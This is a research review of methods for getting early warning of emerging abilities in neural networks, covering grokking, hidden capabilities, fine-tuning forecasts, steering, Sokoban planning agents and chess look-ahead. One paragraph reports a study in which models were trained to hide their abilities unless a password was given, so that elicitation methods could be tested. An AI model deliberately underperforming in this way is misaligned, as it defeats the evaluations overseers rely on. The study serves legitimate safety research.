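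Rising variance and rising correlation between successive values are not reliable warning signs even in natural systems. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) looked for both in a cloud-cover system with five variables and found that variance rose for only one variable and correlation for none. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems that are pulled back toward equilibrium more and more strongly before they switch, so variance and correlation fall.

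For the analogy to carry over to training, the network would have to hover around a stable state while something slowly weakened that state. The transition would also have to result from this weakening, and checkpoints would have to be frequent enough to measure recovery. Most training runs fit these conditions poorly because the weights keep drifting, so there is often no stable state to return to. Developers also tend to lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which shrinks the fluctuations for reasons unrelated to any transition.

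The long plateau before grokking is a better match. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple classifier in which the overfitting and generalising solutions exchange stability at a critical value of a parameter of the problem. Near that value, training can stay close to the wrong solution for a very long time. But the parameter is fixed for the whole run, unlike the pollution that may build up in a lake until it tips. Slow training in the classifier is therefore a sign that the problem is close to the critical value, not that the jump will come soon.

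*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* also draws the comparison with tipping points. On its fitted curve, when the entropy's distance from its critical value halves, the remaining waiting time falls to about a third. This is compatible with an approaching tipping point, but many other processes also speed up towards the end. A more direct test would be to disturb the weights at successive checkpoints and time the recovery.

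### Heat capacity and curvature

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) use a related idea from physics. According to Howe, they derive warning indicators from the heat capacity of a "2-RDM" and apply them to four kinds of transition. In physics, a 2-RDM is a matrix that summarises the state of pairs of particles in a larger system. The indicators are spectral, meaning they come from the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how variation is spread over different directions. A physical system's heat capacity is proportional to the variance of its energy at a given temperature, and it often peaks at a phase transition. The indicator is therefore related to the rising variance that ecologists look for.

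Howe objects that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time, false-alarm rate, calibrated interval or comparison with simpler baselines, so the indicators may also move when nothing follows.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) included runs that never generalised. It used the same measure Xu applied to SCAN and nested brackets, which tests whether the order of two training steps matters. The tasks were six operations in arithmetic modulo 97. With the same training settings, networks grokked four of them but never the other two. In all 12 runs that grokked, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. But in the runs that never generalised, the measure still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well above the tenfold rise the alarm requires. It eventually reached at least 513 times its early value in the runs that grokked,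 so a threshold of 100 would have separated the two groups. However, their curves overlapped early on, and waiting for the higher threshold would shorten the warning.

Whether other general measures change before or after grokking depends on the task. Xu tracked the share of the weights' movement that lay along a single direction. On nested brackets, this share began to fall before grokking, but on SCAN it kept rising during and after grokking.

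One spectral measure in Xu's arithmetic experiments, the gap between two eigenvalues computed from recent weight updates, looks more promising. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs, but it shrank in only one of 12 controls. Xu trained the controls without weight decay, however, so the difference may come from weight decay rather than the approach of grokking. The two operations that never grokked under the same settings would make better controls.

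### A lead of 34,200 steps that disappeared

One of the forecasters in Howe's work on grokking was a spectral probe that needed no labels, so nobody had to specify what structure the network was learning. On the existing runs, it had a validated lead of 34,200 steps, more than three times that of Howe's best forecaster on ordinary runs. Howe then preregistered a confirmation test and trained new networks, and the probe gave false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe had largely been detecting the experimental interventions rather than signs of approaching generalisation.

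A probe that detects only an intervention can still score well, because interventions also change the outcome. Suppose researchers add an extra training objective to 50 of 100 runs. Of those 50, 40 generalise, compared with five of the other 50. A probe that detects only the extra objective will raise an alarm in 40 of the 45 runs that generalise and in 10 of the 55 that don't. It can do so almost from the first step, giving it a very long lead time. Yet it can't distinguish the 40 successes from the 10 failures among the runs with the objective. Testing it on a held-out share of the same 100 runs won't reveal the problem, because the objective is just as informative there.

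Developers of large models often make similar changes, such as switching to new data or starting a separate stage of training on long tasks. A general measure of the network's state will probably respond to such a change. To find out whether it also responds to an approaching ability, the developer would need a run with the same change but with that ability blocked. The developer must therefore know which ability to block before counting the method's false alarms, even if the method requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

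### A change without a name

Even a general signal with a long lead and few false alarms would indicate only that something in the network was changing, and the cause could be trivial. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) look for sharp changes in a model's output probabilities, without using its hidden states. When they prompted Pythia models with a bare number, the output changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, encodes most numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two.

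Arnold and colleagues also applied the method to training by comparing outputs from checkpoints before and after each candidate point. The method can therefore confirm a transition only once later checkpoints exist. Some transitions coincided with rapid changes in the distribution of the weights, which suggests that a general internal measure won't always change before behaviour does. Outputs for different prompts also changed at different times, so the method gives some indication of what the model is learning.

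Developers can also identify a change by looking at which training examples it affects. POLCA, a method described by Barez and colleagues, groups examples whose losses follow similar paths during training. It can recover concepts that a model learns abruptly, even when the average loss shows nothing unusual. If one group consisted of long tasks with many dependent steps, the developer would have a useful clue to what had changed, but the model would already be getting better at predicting those examples.

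The absence of a signal is not very reassuring either. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to affect the LLC enough to appear as separate stages. An ability to plan could matter a great deal in agentic work but have little effect on the average loss over ordinary text, so it might not show up in the LLC curve. If a warning did appear, the developer could save checkpoints more often and run a broad set of tests, but would have no reason to choose a 16-hour coding task over any other test.

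## Abilities present before prompting reveals them

Even a developer who knows which ability to test for can get a misleading result, because a network may have the ability and still fail the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Researchers who study language models usually guard against crediting a model with competence it lacks, and pay much less attention to the risk of missing competence it has.

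A base model, trained only to continue text, may fail a test because it doesn't answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks what someone will do when they are mistaken about the facts. The probabilities the model gives to alternative continuations may still show competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests using such probabilities to measure competence and prompted answers to measure performance. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), internal measures of linguistic knowledge were higher than scores on language tasks. Training models to follow instructions raised the task scores but barely changed the internal measures.

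Internal measures can also overstate what a model can do, as He and colleagues found with probes. A stricter test is whether an intervention gets the network to complete the task. A hidden capability is one that an internal intervention can bring out but ordinary prompting cannot. If capabilities are regularly hidden at first, interventions could detect them earlier than ordinary tests.

### Small blue circles

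In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for a stage at which small image generators have an ability that prompting does not yet reveal. Each training picture was 32 pixels square and showed one circle. The generators trained on 2,048 pictures of each of three kinds of circle: large red, large blue and small red. The training set had no small blue circles, so drawing one required combining a size and a color that had never appeared together. The prompt was a short list of numbers for the circle's size and its amounts of red, green and blue.

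Park and colleagues tracked the model's learning in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each property. At successive checkpoints, they asked the model for small blue circles and used a separate classifier to judge the pictures. They then plotted how often the colour was right on the first axis and how often the size was right on the second. A model that always draws small red circles is at (0, 1), and one that always draws small blue circles is at (1, 1).

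When the training pictures used similar shades of red and blue but clearly different sizes, the generators learned size first and drew small red circles, a kind they had seen in training. Their path later turned sharply towards (1, 1). Park and colleagues suspected that by the time of this turn the generators could already vary colour and size independently, even though they still drew the wrong pictures.

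The turn was not obvious from the loss curve or the accuracy curve. The measurement that showed it is still behavioural, since it comes from the pictures. Each property earns credit separately, as in the step scores a developer might use for long tasks.

### Bringing out the ability at step 6,000

To test their suspicion, Park and colleagues intervened on the vector h into which the network converts the prompt. They computed

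h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

where h_blue is the part of h that lies along a direction for strong blue, h_large is the same for large size, and α and β set the strengths. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 4 and of β from 0.1 to 1. They also tried "overprompting", which leaves the network alone and asks for a more extreme colour. If the normal prompt for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), an overprompt might be (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

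In all five runs, the intervention produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompts failed throughout in some runs and worked from about step 8,000 in others. In the latter, the intervention's lead of about 2,000 steps was a quarter of the training that ordinary prompting needed.

Warnings in the runs where ordinary prompting never worked are false alarms if they are meant to predict success with an ordinary prompt. But anyone who found the right prompt could have used the ability, so a developer worried about misuse should probably count them as correct.

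Overprompting also worked from about step 6,000 in all five runs, so access to the network's internals revealed the ability no earlier than a better prompt did. The experiment is good evidence that an ability can exist before standard tests show it, but much weaker evidence that detecting it requires an internal signal.

The generators seem to have been late in learning to translate the prompt. Park and colleagues took the prompt-processing part of the network from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. In some runs, this let the earlier checkpoints draw small blue circles from about the point in training when the other methods started to work. In other runs it failed, so this explanation may not cover every case.

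The gap was much longer on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. A generator trained without pictures of women in hats still could not produce them from ordinary prompts after 2 million steps. With interventions, accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. Park and colleagues think the delay before ordinary prompts work can be arbitrarily long, so their method can't forecast when it will end.

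They also found that the timing of the hidden ability hardly depended on the random seed. The timing may vary more in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia models trained with different seeds and found that abilities could appear abruptly and at random times. They appeared when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needed.

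### Forecasting larger models by fine-tuning smaller ones

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed weights instead of activations to forecast what larger models would do. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). When prompted with a few examples, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints performed at or close to chance on all four, while the larger models rose above chance by the end of training.

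Snell and colleagues describe performance on a task as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the starting level and A is the slope. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so the ability appears in weaker models, which have a higher loss. With D fine-tuning examples, the threshold is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

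where k, α and C are fitted numbers. To forecast when ordinary prompting will work, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose the fit gives k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8. The loss threshold is then 2.16 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.00 with 100, and 1.84 with the five examples in a prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would see the ability after fine-tuning on 100 examples but not with a prompt. The developer would forecast that prompting will start to work when a later model's loss falls to 1.84.

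Snell and colleagues fitted the relation using only the smallest models and checked it against the larger ones. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold.

| Task | Error using all 3-billion-parameter checkpoints (nats) | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 |
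| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 |

This forecasts an ability in models that the fit did not include, which few internal methods have done. But 0.1 nats can be a wide margin. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models like LLaMA 2 would start to solve problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. They put the threshold 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, a loss that corresponded to about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained the larger model needed to test this forecast.

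The fits can also be sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets for each amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, using only one subset of each size gave an error of 1.557 nats, while using only the other gave 0.035. Without larger models to check against, a developer might not know which forecast to believe.

### Comparing the two as warnings

The intervention on Park's image generators tests whether the current checkpoint already has an ability. Snell and colleagues use fine-tuning to forecast how good a later model must be before it shows the ability without help. Both methods change the network and then score its outputs, so neither gives a warning from internal states alone.

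Whether the threshold moves seems to depend on the kind of tuning. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that prefix tuning, which adds learned vectors in front of the prompt and leaves the weights alone, did not move it. Rank-1 LoRA, a very restricted change to the weights, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. The language models may therefore have been at an earlier stage than Park's generators were at step 6,000, when a more extreme prompt was enough to reveal the ability.

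Both methods would be harder to use on long-horizon capabilities. An intervention needs a direction to amplify, and "blue" is much easier to specify than "keeps a project on track for two days". Fine-tuning needs examples, and the smallest useful sets in Snell and colleagues' experiments often contained a few hundred, far more than the number of very long tasks in METR's suite. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

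### Did the researchers create the ability?

The intervention or fine-tuning may have created the ability it was supposed to reveal. Fine-tuning on enough examples can teach a model something new, and so can an intervention if researchers optimise a vector of several thousand numbers until the model gives the right answers.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the formation of a new one, but their forecasts can be accurate either way. They checked the forecasts against larger models that had acquired the ability through ordinary training.

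The objection is more serious for Park and colleagues, who claim the checkpoint already had the ability. Their best answer is that none of the methods worked before the sudden turn. If adding more blue to the prompt vector were enough to create the ability, it should have worked at earlier checkpoints too. The intervention also has only two adjustable strengths, so it can supply little information about how to draw a small blue circle.

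For fine-tuning, researchers can measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure that uses each training example's loss just before the model trains on it:

excess description length = sum of these losses − n × final test loss

where n is the number of examples. Take two models that both start by guessing on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, at a loss of 1 bit each, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits. If one reaches 0.1 after three examples, its excess is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 1,000, its excess is about 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the model that needed 2.7 bits probably had most of the ability already.

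*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of language models. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and in some cases a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had already learned. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the number of trainable parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

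Needing only a small amount of information to show an ability doesn't prove that a model already had it. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a model might learn a simple new rule from very little information. This explanation seems less likely for a complex skill such as multi-step reasoning.

### Steering base models to reason

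The most thorough controls for an intervention on language models come from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They compared base models with versions that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. For each pair, they fitted 5 to 15 vectors, each meant to make the base model do one kind of reasoning step. They then used the reasoning model to choose which vector to add and when, while the base model wrote the text.

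With steering, Qwen2.5-32B's score on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models across four pairs in which the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It closed only 11% when the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. This suggests that reinforcement learning draws mainly on skills the base model already has, while imitation adds new ones, although the steering vectors may simply have been harder to fit for imitation.

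Venhoff and colleagues ran their controls on two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of reasoning step at random closed only 20% to 28% of it, and steering with random vectors of the same size made the base model worse than no steering. The benefit therefore came from using particular directions at suitable moments, rather than from adding just any vectors.

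The method could not have warned a developer in advance, because it needs the finished reasoning model both to fit the vectors and to decide when to use them. It is also debatable whether a base model can reason if it can carry out each step but can't choose when to, since that choice may be most of the difficulty in long tasks.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a direction computed from a base model's activations caused the finetuned reasoning model to backtrack, meaning that it abandoned one line of thought and tried another. Adding the same direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The representation existed before the behaviour, as a precursor would, but we don't know how many other directions in the base model never lead to a new behaviour.

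### Steering during pretraining

The language-model studies closest to Park's experiment test interventions at successive checkpoints, but on traits and emotions instead of problem-solving. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from OLMo-3-7B. Steering with these directions worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and could be as strong at checkpoints where prompting rarely brought out the trait as at later ones. Results were broadly similar on Apertus-8B. However, extracting a direction requires some prompted responses that show the trait, so the method can't find a trait that prompting never reveals.

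*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order. Prompting could make CrystalCoder, another open model, express anger well before steering could. Steering began to work only about 68% of the way through training. Part of the delay may come from using the same steering strength at every checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted the strength because the size of the hidden states changes a great deal during pretraining.

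A failed intervention is poor evidence that an ability is missing. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompting with examples worked fairly well, but activation steering was ineffective.

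## A Sokoban agent that learns to plan

Interventions can also redirect planning, at least in small agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have read plans from these agents' hidden states, altered the plans and watched the agents follow the altered versions. They have also looked for plans at checkpoints from early in training, so their work can help us check whether an internal plan appears before the behaviour it supports.

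### Irreversible moves

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and tries to get every box onto a target. As *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, the player can't pull boxes, so many moves are irreversible and one mistake can make a level unsolvable. For example, a box pushed into a corner can never be moved again. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also be a mistake if it blocks the only corridor to another target. A player who takes every easy gain will often get stuck, and the error may not show until many moves later.

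The agents in this research play on an 8×8 area with four boxes. A program generates the levels, and the test levels do not appear in training, so memorised solutions do not help.

### An agent without a built-in model

Most planning programs use a model of the game to simulate moves and compare the results. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that had no such model. It learned only from rewards: ten points for finishing a level, one for each box pushed onto a target, minus one for each box pushed off, and a small penalty for every step.

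The agent's network has three layers, and each layer holds a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these vectors three times before each move, mixing in information from neighbouring squares, and carries them over to the next move. Because each square has its own vectors, the hidden state is laid out like the board, which later made it much easier to read.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels straight from the generator. The agent from *Imagination-Augmented Agents*, which does simulate moves with an explicit model, solved 84% when Guez and colleagues retrained it in their set-up.

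An agent could still score well by using many learned responses rather than planning, so Guez and colleagues tested whether their agent benefited from extra computation. They held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept updating. The board doesn't change during these steps, so any improvement has to come from further computation on the same information. On medium levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row, the success rate rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

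*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) describes a similar agent that showed the same effect. Six thinking steps raised its success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. On the levels that it solved only with the extra time, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without that time, and the fourth one sooner. It seems to have stopped taking easy targets that kept it from finishing the level.

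The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. When the agent was given six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared, so most of them were probably a way to gain time to think.

Performing better with extra thinking time is a good behavioural sign of planning, and it is very easy to measure. But it doesn't show what the network computes during the extra steps.

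### Two labels for every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. By this definition, an agent can plan without an explicit model of the game, as long as it predicts consequences in some way.

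The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and gave each square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. They can fill in the labels only after the game, by checking what the agent did.

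A linear probe then predicted each label from the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. For comparison, Bush and colleagues also fitted probes that were given only the board. They scored both with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases that it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the five labels. Accuracy would be misleading, because a probe that always predicted "never" for box pushes would be right on roughly nine squares in ten but have a macro F1 of only about 0.19.

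Averaging the published scores for each label gives these results, using the best layer for the hidden-state probes:

| What the probe sees | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hidden state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state, 3×3 squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The one-square board probe is a weak baseline because the contents of a single square are little help in predicting where a box will go. The 3×3 board probe is a fairer baseline, and a probe on the hidden state for one square still scores about 0.4 higher. Including more squares improves the board probes a lot but the hidden-state probes very little, so the agent seems to have already gathered the relevant information at each square.

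Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its actions for the next ten steps. Probes for these actions took a whole layer as input, with 64 times as many parameters, but did only a little better than probes given the board. The agent organises its plan by place rather than by time. A developer who had looked only for a list of future actions could easily have concluded that the agent had no plan.

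### Search from both ends

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They redrew the arrows after each update and saw some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they met.

The agent also revised routes that would not work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have sealed the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it or reached another box. A few updates later, the agent had switched to a longer route that let it solve the level. The main evidence for the second condition, evaluation, comes from examples like this, which the researchers picked out and interpreted. In a more systematic test, they held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 games, and the decoded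 plan matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra updates.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in the weights of the network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained. Single entries in each square's vector stand for a direction of movement, so the researchers could read the plan without a probe. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same box, other weights make the stronger one suppress the weaker.

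Taufeeque and colleagues then wiped the memory in these entries between moves. Wiping the 59 entries that carry routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the route entries still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of entries.

### Redirecting the agent

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They tried to steer it onto the long one with the probe's directions, adding "never" to the squares along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For each type of level, they rotated and reflected 25 designs to make 200. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

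| Layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may be enough to stop the agent from taking it. The probe directions still did much better in most cases, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

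In another set of 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight in made the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking time and most of them with it. Adding one or two arrows to the hidden state also let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This capability was barely hidden under the definition used for hidden capabilities, because anyone could bring it out by making the agent wait.

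These are hand-built levels with a clear choice between two routes. On ordinary levels, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often an intervention made the agent take a different action that they had chosen. Interventions using probe directions succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movement but only 20.7% for agent movement. Intervening directly on the entries that carry the routes raised these figures to 86.3% and 53.2%. The agent's own route matters only when it isn't pushing a box, which explains part of the gap between box and agent movement. They also found that the probes put weight on entries that merely correlate with the plan, which is another reason a probe may fail at a different checkpoint.

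### Did the plan come before the behaviour?

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps, a fifth of the agent's training. They fitted new probes at each checkpoint, because the labels depend on how the agent plays and its play kept changing. They also tested the agent at each checkpoint on 1,000 medium levels and counted how many more it solved with five thinking steps than without them. Across checkpoints, probe score was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved, and Bush and colleagues conclude that the plan representations and the planning behaviour emerge together.

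The representations and the planning ability emerge together, which is disappointing for early warning. The appendices add detail but show no lead time. They show that the representations form mostly at the start of training and improve slightly after that. The ability to refine a plan during thinking steps also appears early. Thinking improves the plan at the same checkpoints where it helps the agent solve more levels, and the pattern is similar in all three layers.

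There could still be a short lead. The main plot has no time axis, so a lead would appear only as a bend, where probe scores rise while the number of extra levels stays near zero, and then the extra levels climb. Bush and colleagues write that the agent benefits reliably only once its representations are "sufficiently formed", which would fit a bend. But they set no threshold for either quantity, so there are no dates from which to calculate a lead.

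The way they counted extra levels could also produce a bend. According to the appendix, an extra level is one that the agent solves only with thinking steps. This leaves out levels that it solves only without them. In Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' finished agent, six thinking steps gained 6.87% of levels and lost 2.23%, so counting only the gains would overstate the benefit by almost half. Early in training, when the true benefit might be five levels in 1,000, random variation could easily hide it or look like it. The behaviour would then seem to start later than it did.

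The probes are also limited by their labels, which are the agent's later moves. A probe can score well only if those moves are predictable, so it will score poorly on an agent that still moves largely at random, even if that agent has already developed much of the machinery for planning. This dependence on behaviour makes the probes unlikely to give warning long before the agent visibly plans.

### Looking for the machinery in the weights

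Measuring the weights avoids that problem. Taufeeque and colleagues went back through the checkpoints of their network to find when competing routes began to suppress each other. For the weights that connect the route entries, they computed

score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight from one direction to another. The score went from −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

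This change is sharp partly because of the formula. The score is +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are, so values of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same score as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. At 19 million steps the weights had the right signs, but they kept growing long afterwards.

Results from Guez and colleagues' agent and from the one that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained give a rough timeline:

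| Training steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 10–19 million | Weights for suppressing rival routes take on the right signs |
| 20 million | Guez and colleagues' agent solves 80% of ordinary levels |
| 70 million | Most of the benefit from thinking time is present |
| 100 million | The later agent solves 95.4% of ordinary levels and 47.9% of medium ones |
| 2 billion | It solves 99.3% and 76.6% |

The weights changed more than 80 million steps before the agent could solve half of the medium levels, but barely before it could solve most ordinary levels. A developer could also have anticipated success on medium levels from the score on ordinary ones, which was already high at 20 million steps. The weights would have to predict the timing of that success better than the score does, and we can't tell from one training run whether they do. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more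 networks with different random seeds, but examined those networks only after training. They also had to study the finished network before they knew which weights to measure.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on the event it is meant to predict. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a second network, a ResNet, which can't benefit from thinking steps because it has no memory from one move to the next. A probe for its future box pushes still reached an F1 of 84.5%, about as good as for the recurrent agent. An alarm based on this probe would be false for the event "benefits from thinking time", as in a blocked run, but right for the event "solves puzzles that need foresight", since the ResNet solved 97.9% of ordinary levels.

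The behavioural test can also mislead. After about 200 million steps, the recurrent agent benefited gradually less from thinking time on medium levels, although it was solving more of them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that it had learned better habits for these levels and become better at pausing when it needed to. Someone watching only this measure might have thought that planning was fading.

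### Fifty moves ahead

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that their probe for box pushes could predict at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is much further than the few moves of look-ahead researchers have found in a chess network. It is also longer than most games, since half of the training levels take 30 moves or fewer to solve.

These 50 steps are moves in a game played by a fully trained agent that can already plan. They could give an observer time to stop the agent before it pushes a box into a dead end, but they don't indicate that an agent will learn to plan. Bush and colleagues' checkpoints are a million steps apart, 20,000 times the length of a 50-step plan.

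The length of the plan could still be useful if researchers measured it at successive checkpoints. Bush and colleagues' probe scores combine pushes one move away with pushes dozens of moves away, and the near ones may be predictable without much planning when the agent is standing next to a box. Scoring pushes separately by distance would show whether the agent's plans lengthen gradually during training. Results from a smaller version of the agent, with one layer and one update per move, give some reason to expect a useful signal. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could predict its near pushes well but its distant ones less well, and it did worse on levels that need long plans. Plan length would count as a warning only if it increased before the agent started solving such levels, and by more than the agent's score on shorter levels would have predicted.

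## A chess network that looks ahead

Chess is a harder test of look-ahead than Sokoban because an opponent replies to every move. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is one of the strongest chess engines, and its developers built it to win games, not to study planning. It normally searches before it moves, playing out many continuations and comparing the results. A neural network guides that search by suggesting promising moves. Researchers have switched the search off and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself.

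### Moves without search

The policy network, the part of the network that suggests moves, takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the policy network alone achieves a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. A high rating doesn't prove that the network looks ahead, since it could rely on rules of thumb, such as using a knight to attack two pieces at once.

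The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so every square has its own hidden state at every layer. The final score of a move depends only on the hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved in them.

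The researchers needed positions where rules of thumb fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if Leela solved it and a smaller, weaker version of Leela gave the winning first move a probability below 5%. About 22,500 remained. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move.

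The filter removes puzzles that the weaker network can solve with heuristics, but the stronger network may have better heuristics. The filter also selects for sacrifices like the one on g6. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the evidence for look-ahead is weaker when they land on different squares.

### Three kinds of evidence

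Jenner and colleagues began with patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn, chosen to affect Leela's preferred move a lot and the weaker network's very little. Then they copied the hidden state of one square from the changed position into a run on the original. Doing this at layer 10 for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. They also recorded the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. This largest effect averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

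The second piece of evidence comes from attention heads. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight linking those two landing squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

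Other heads attend to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

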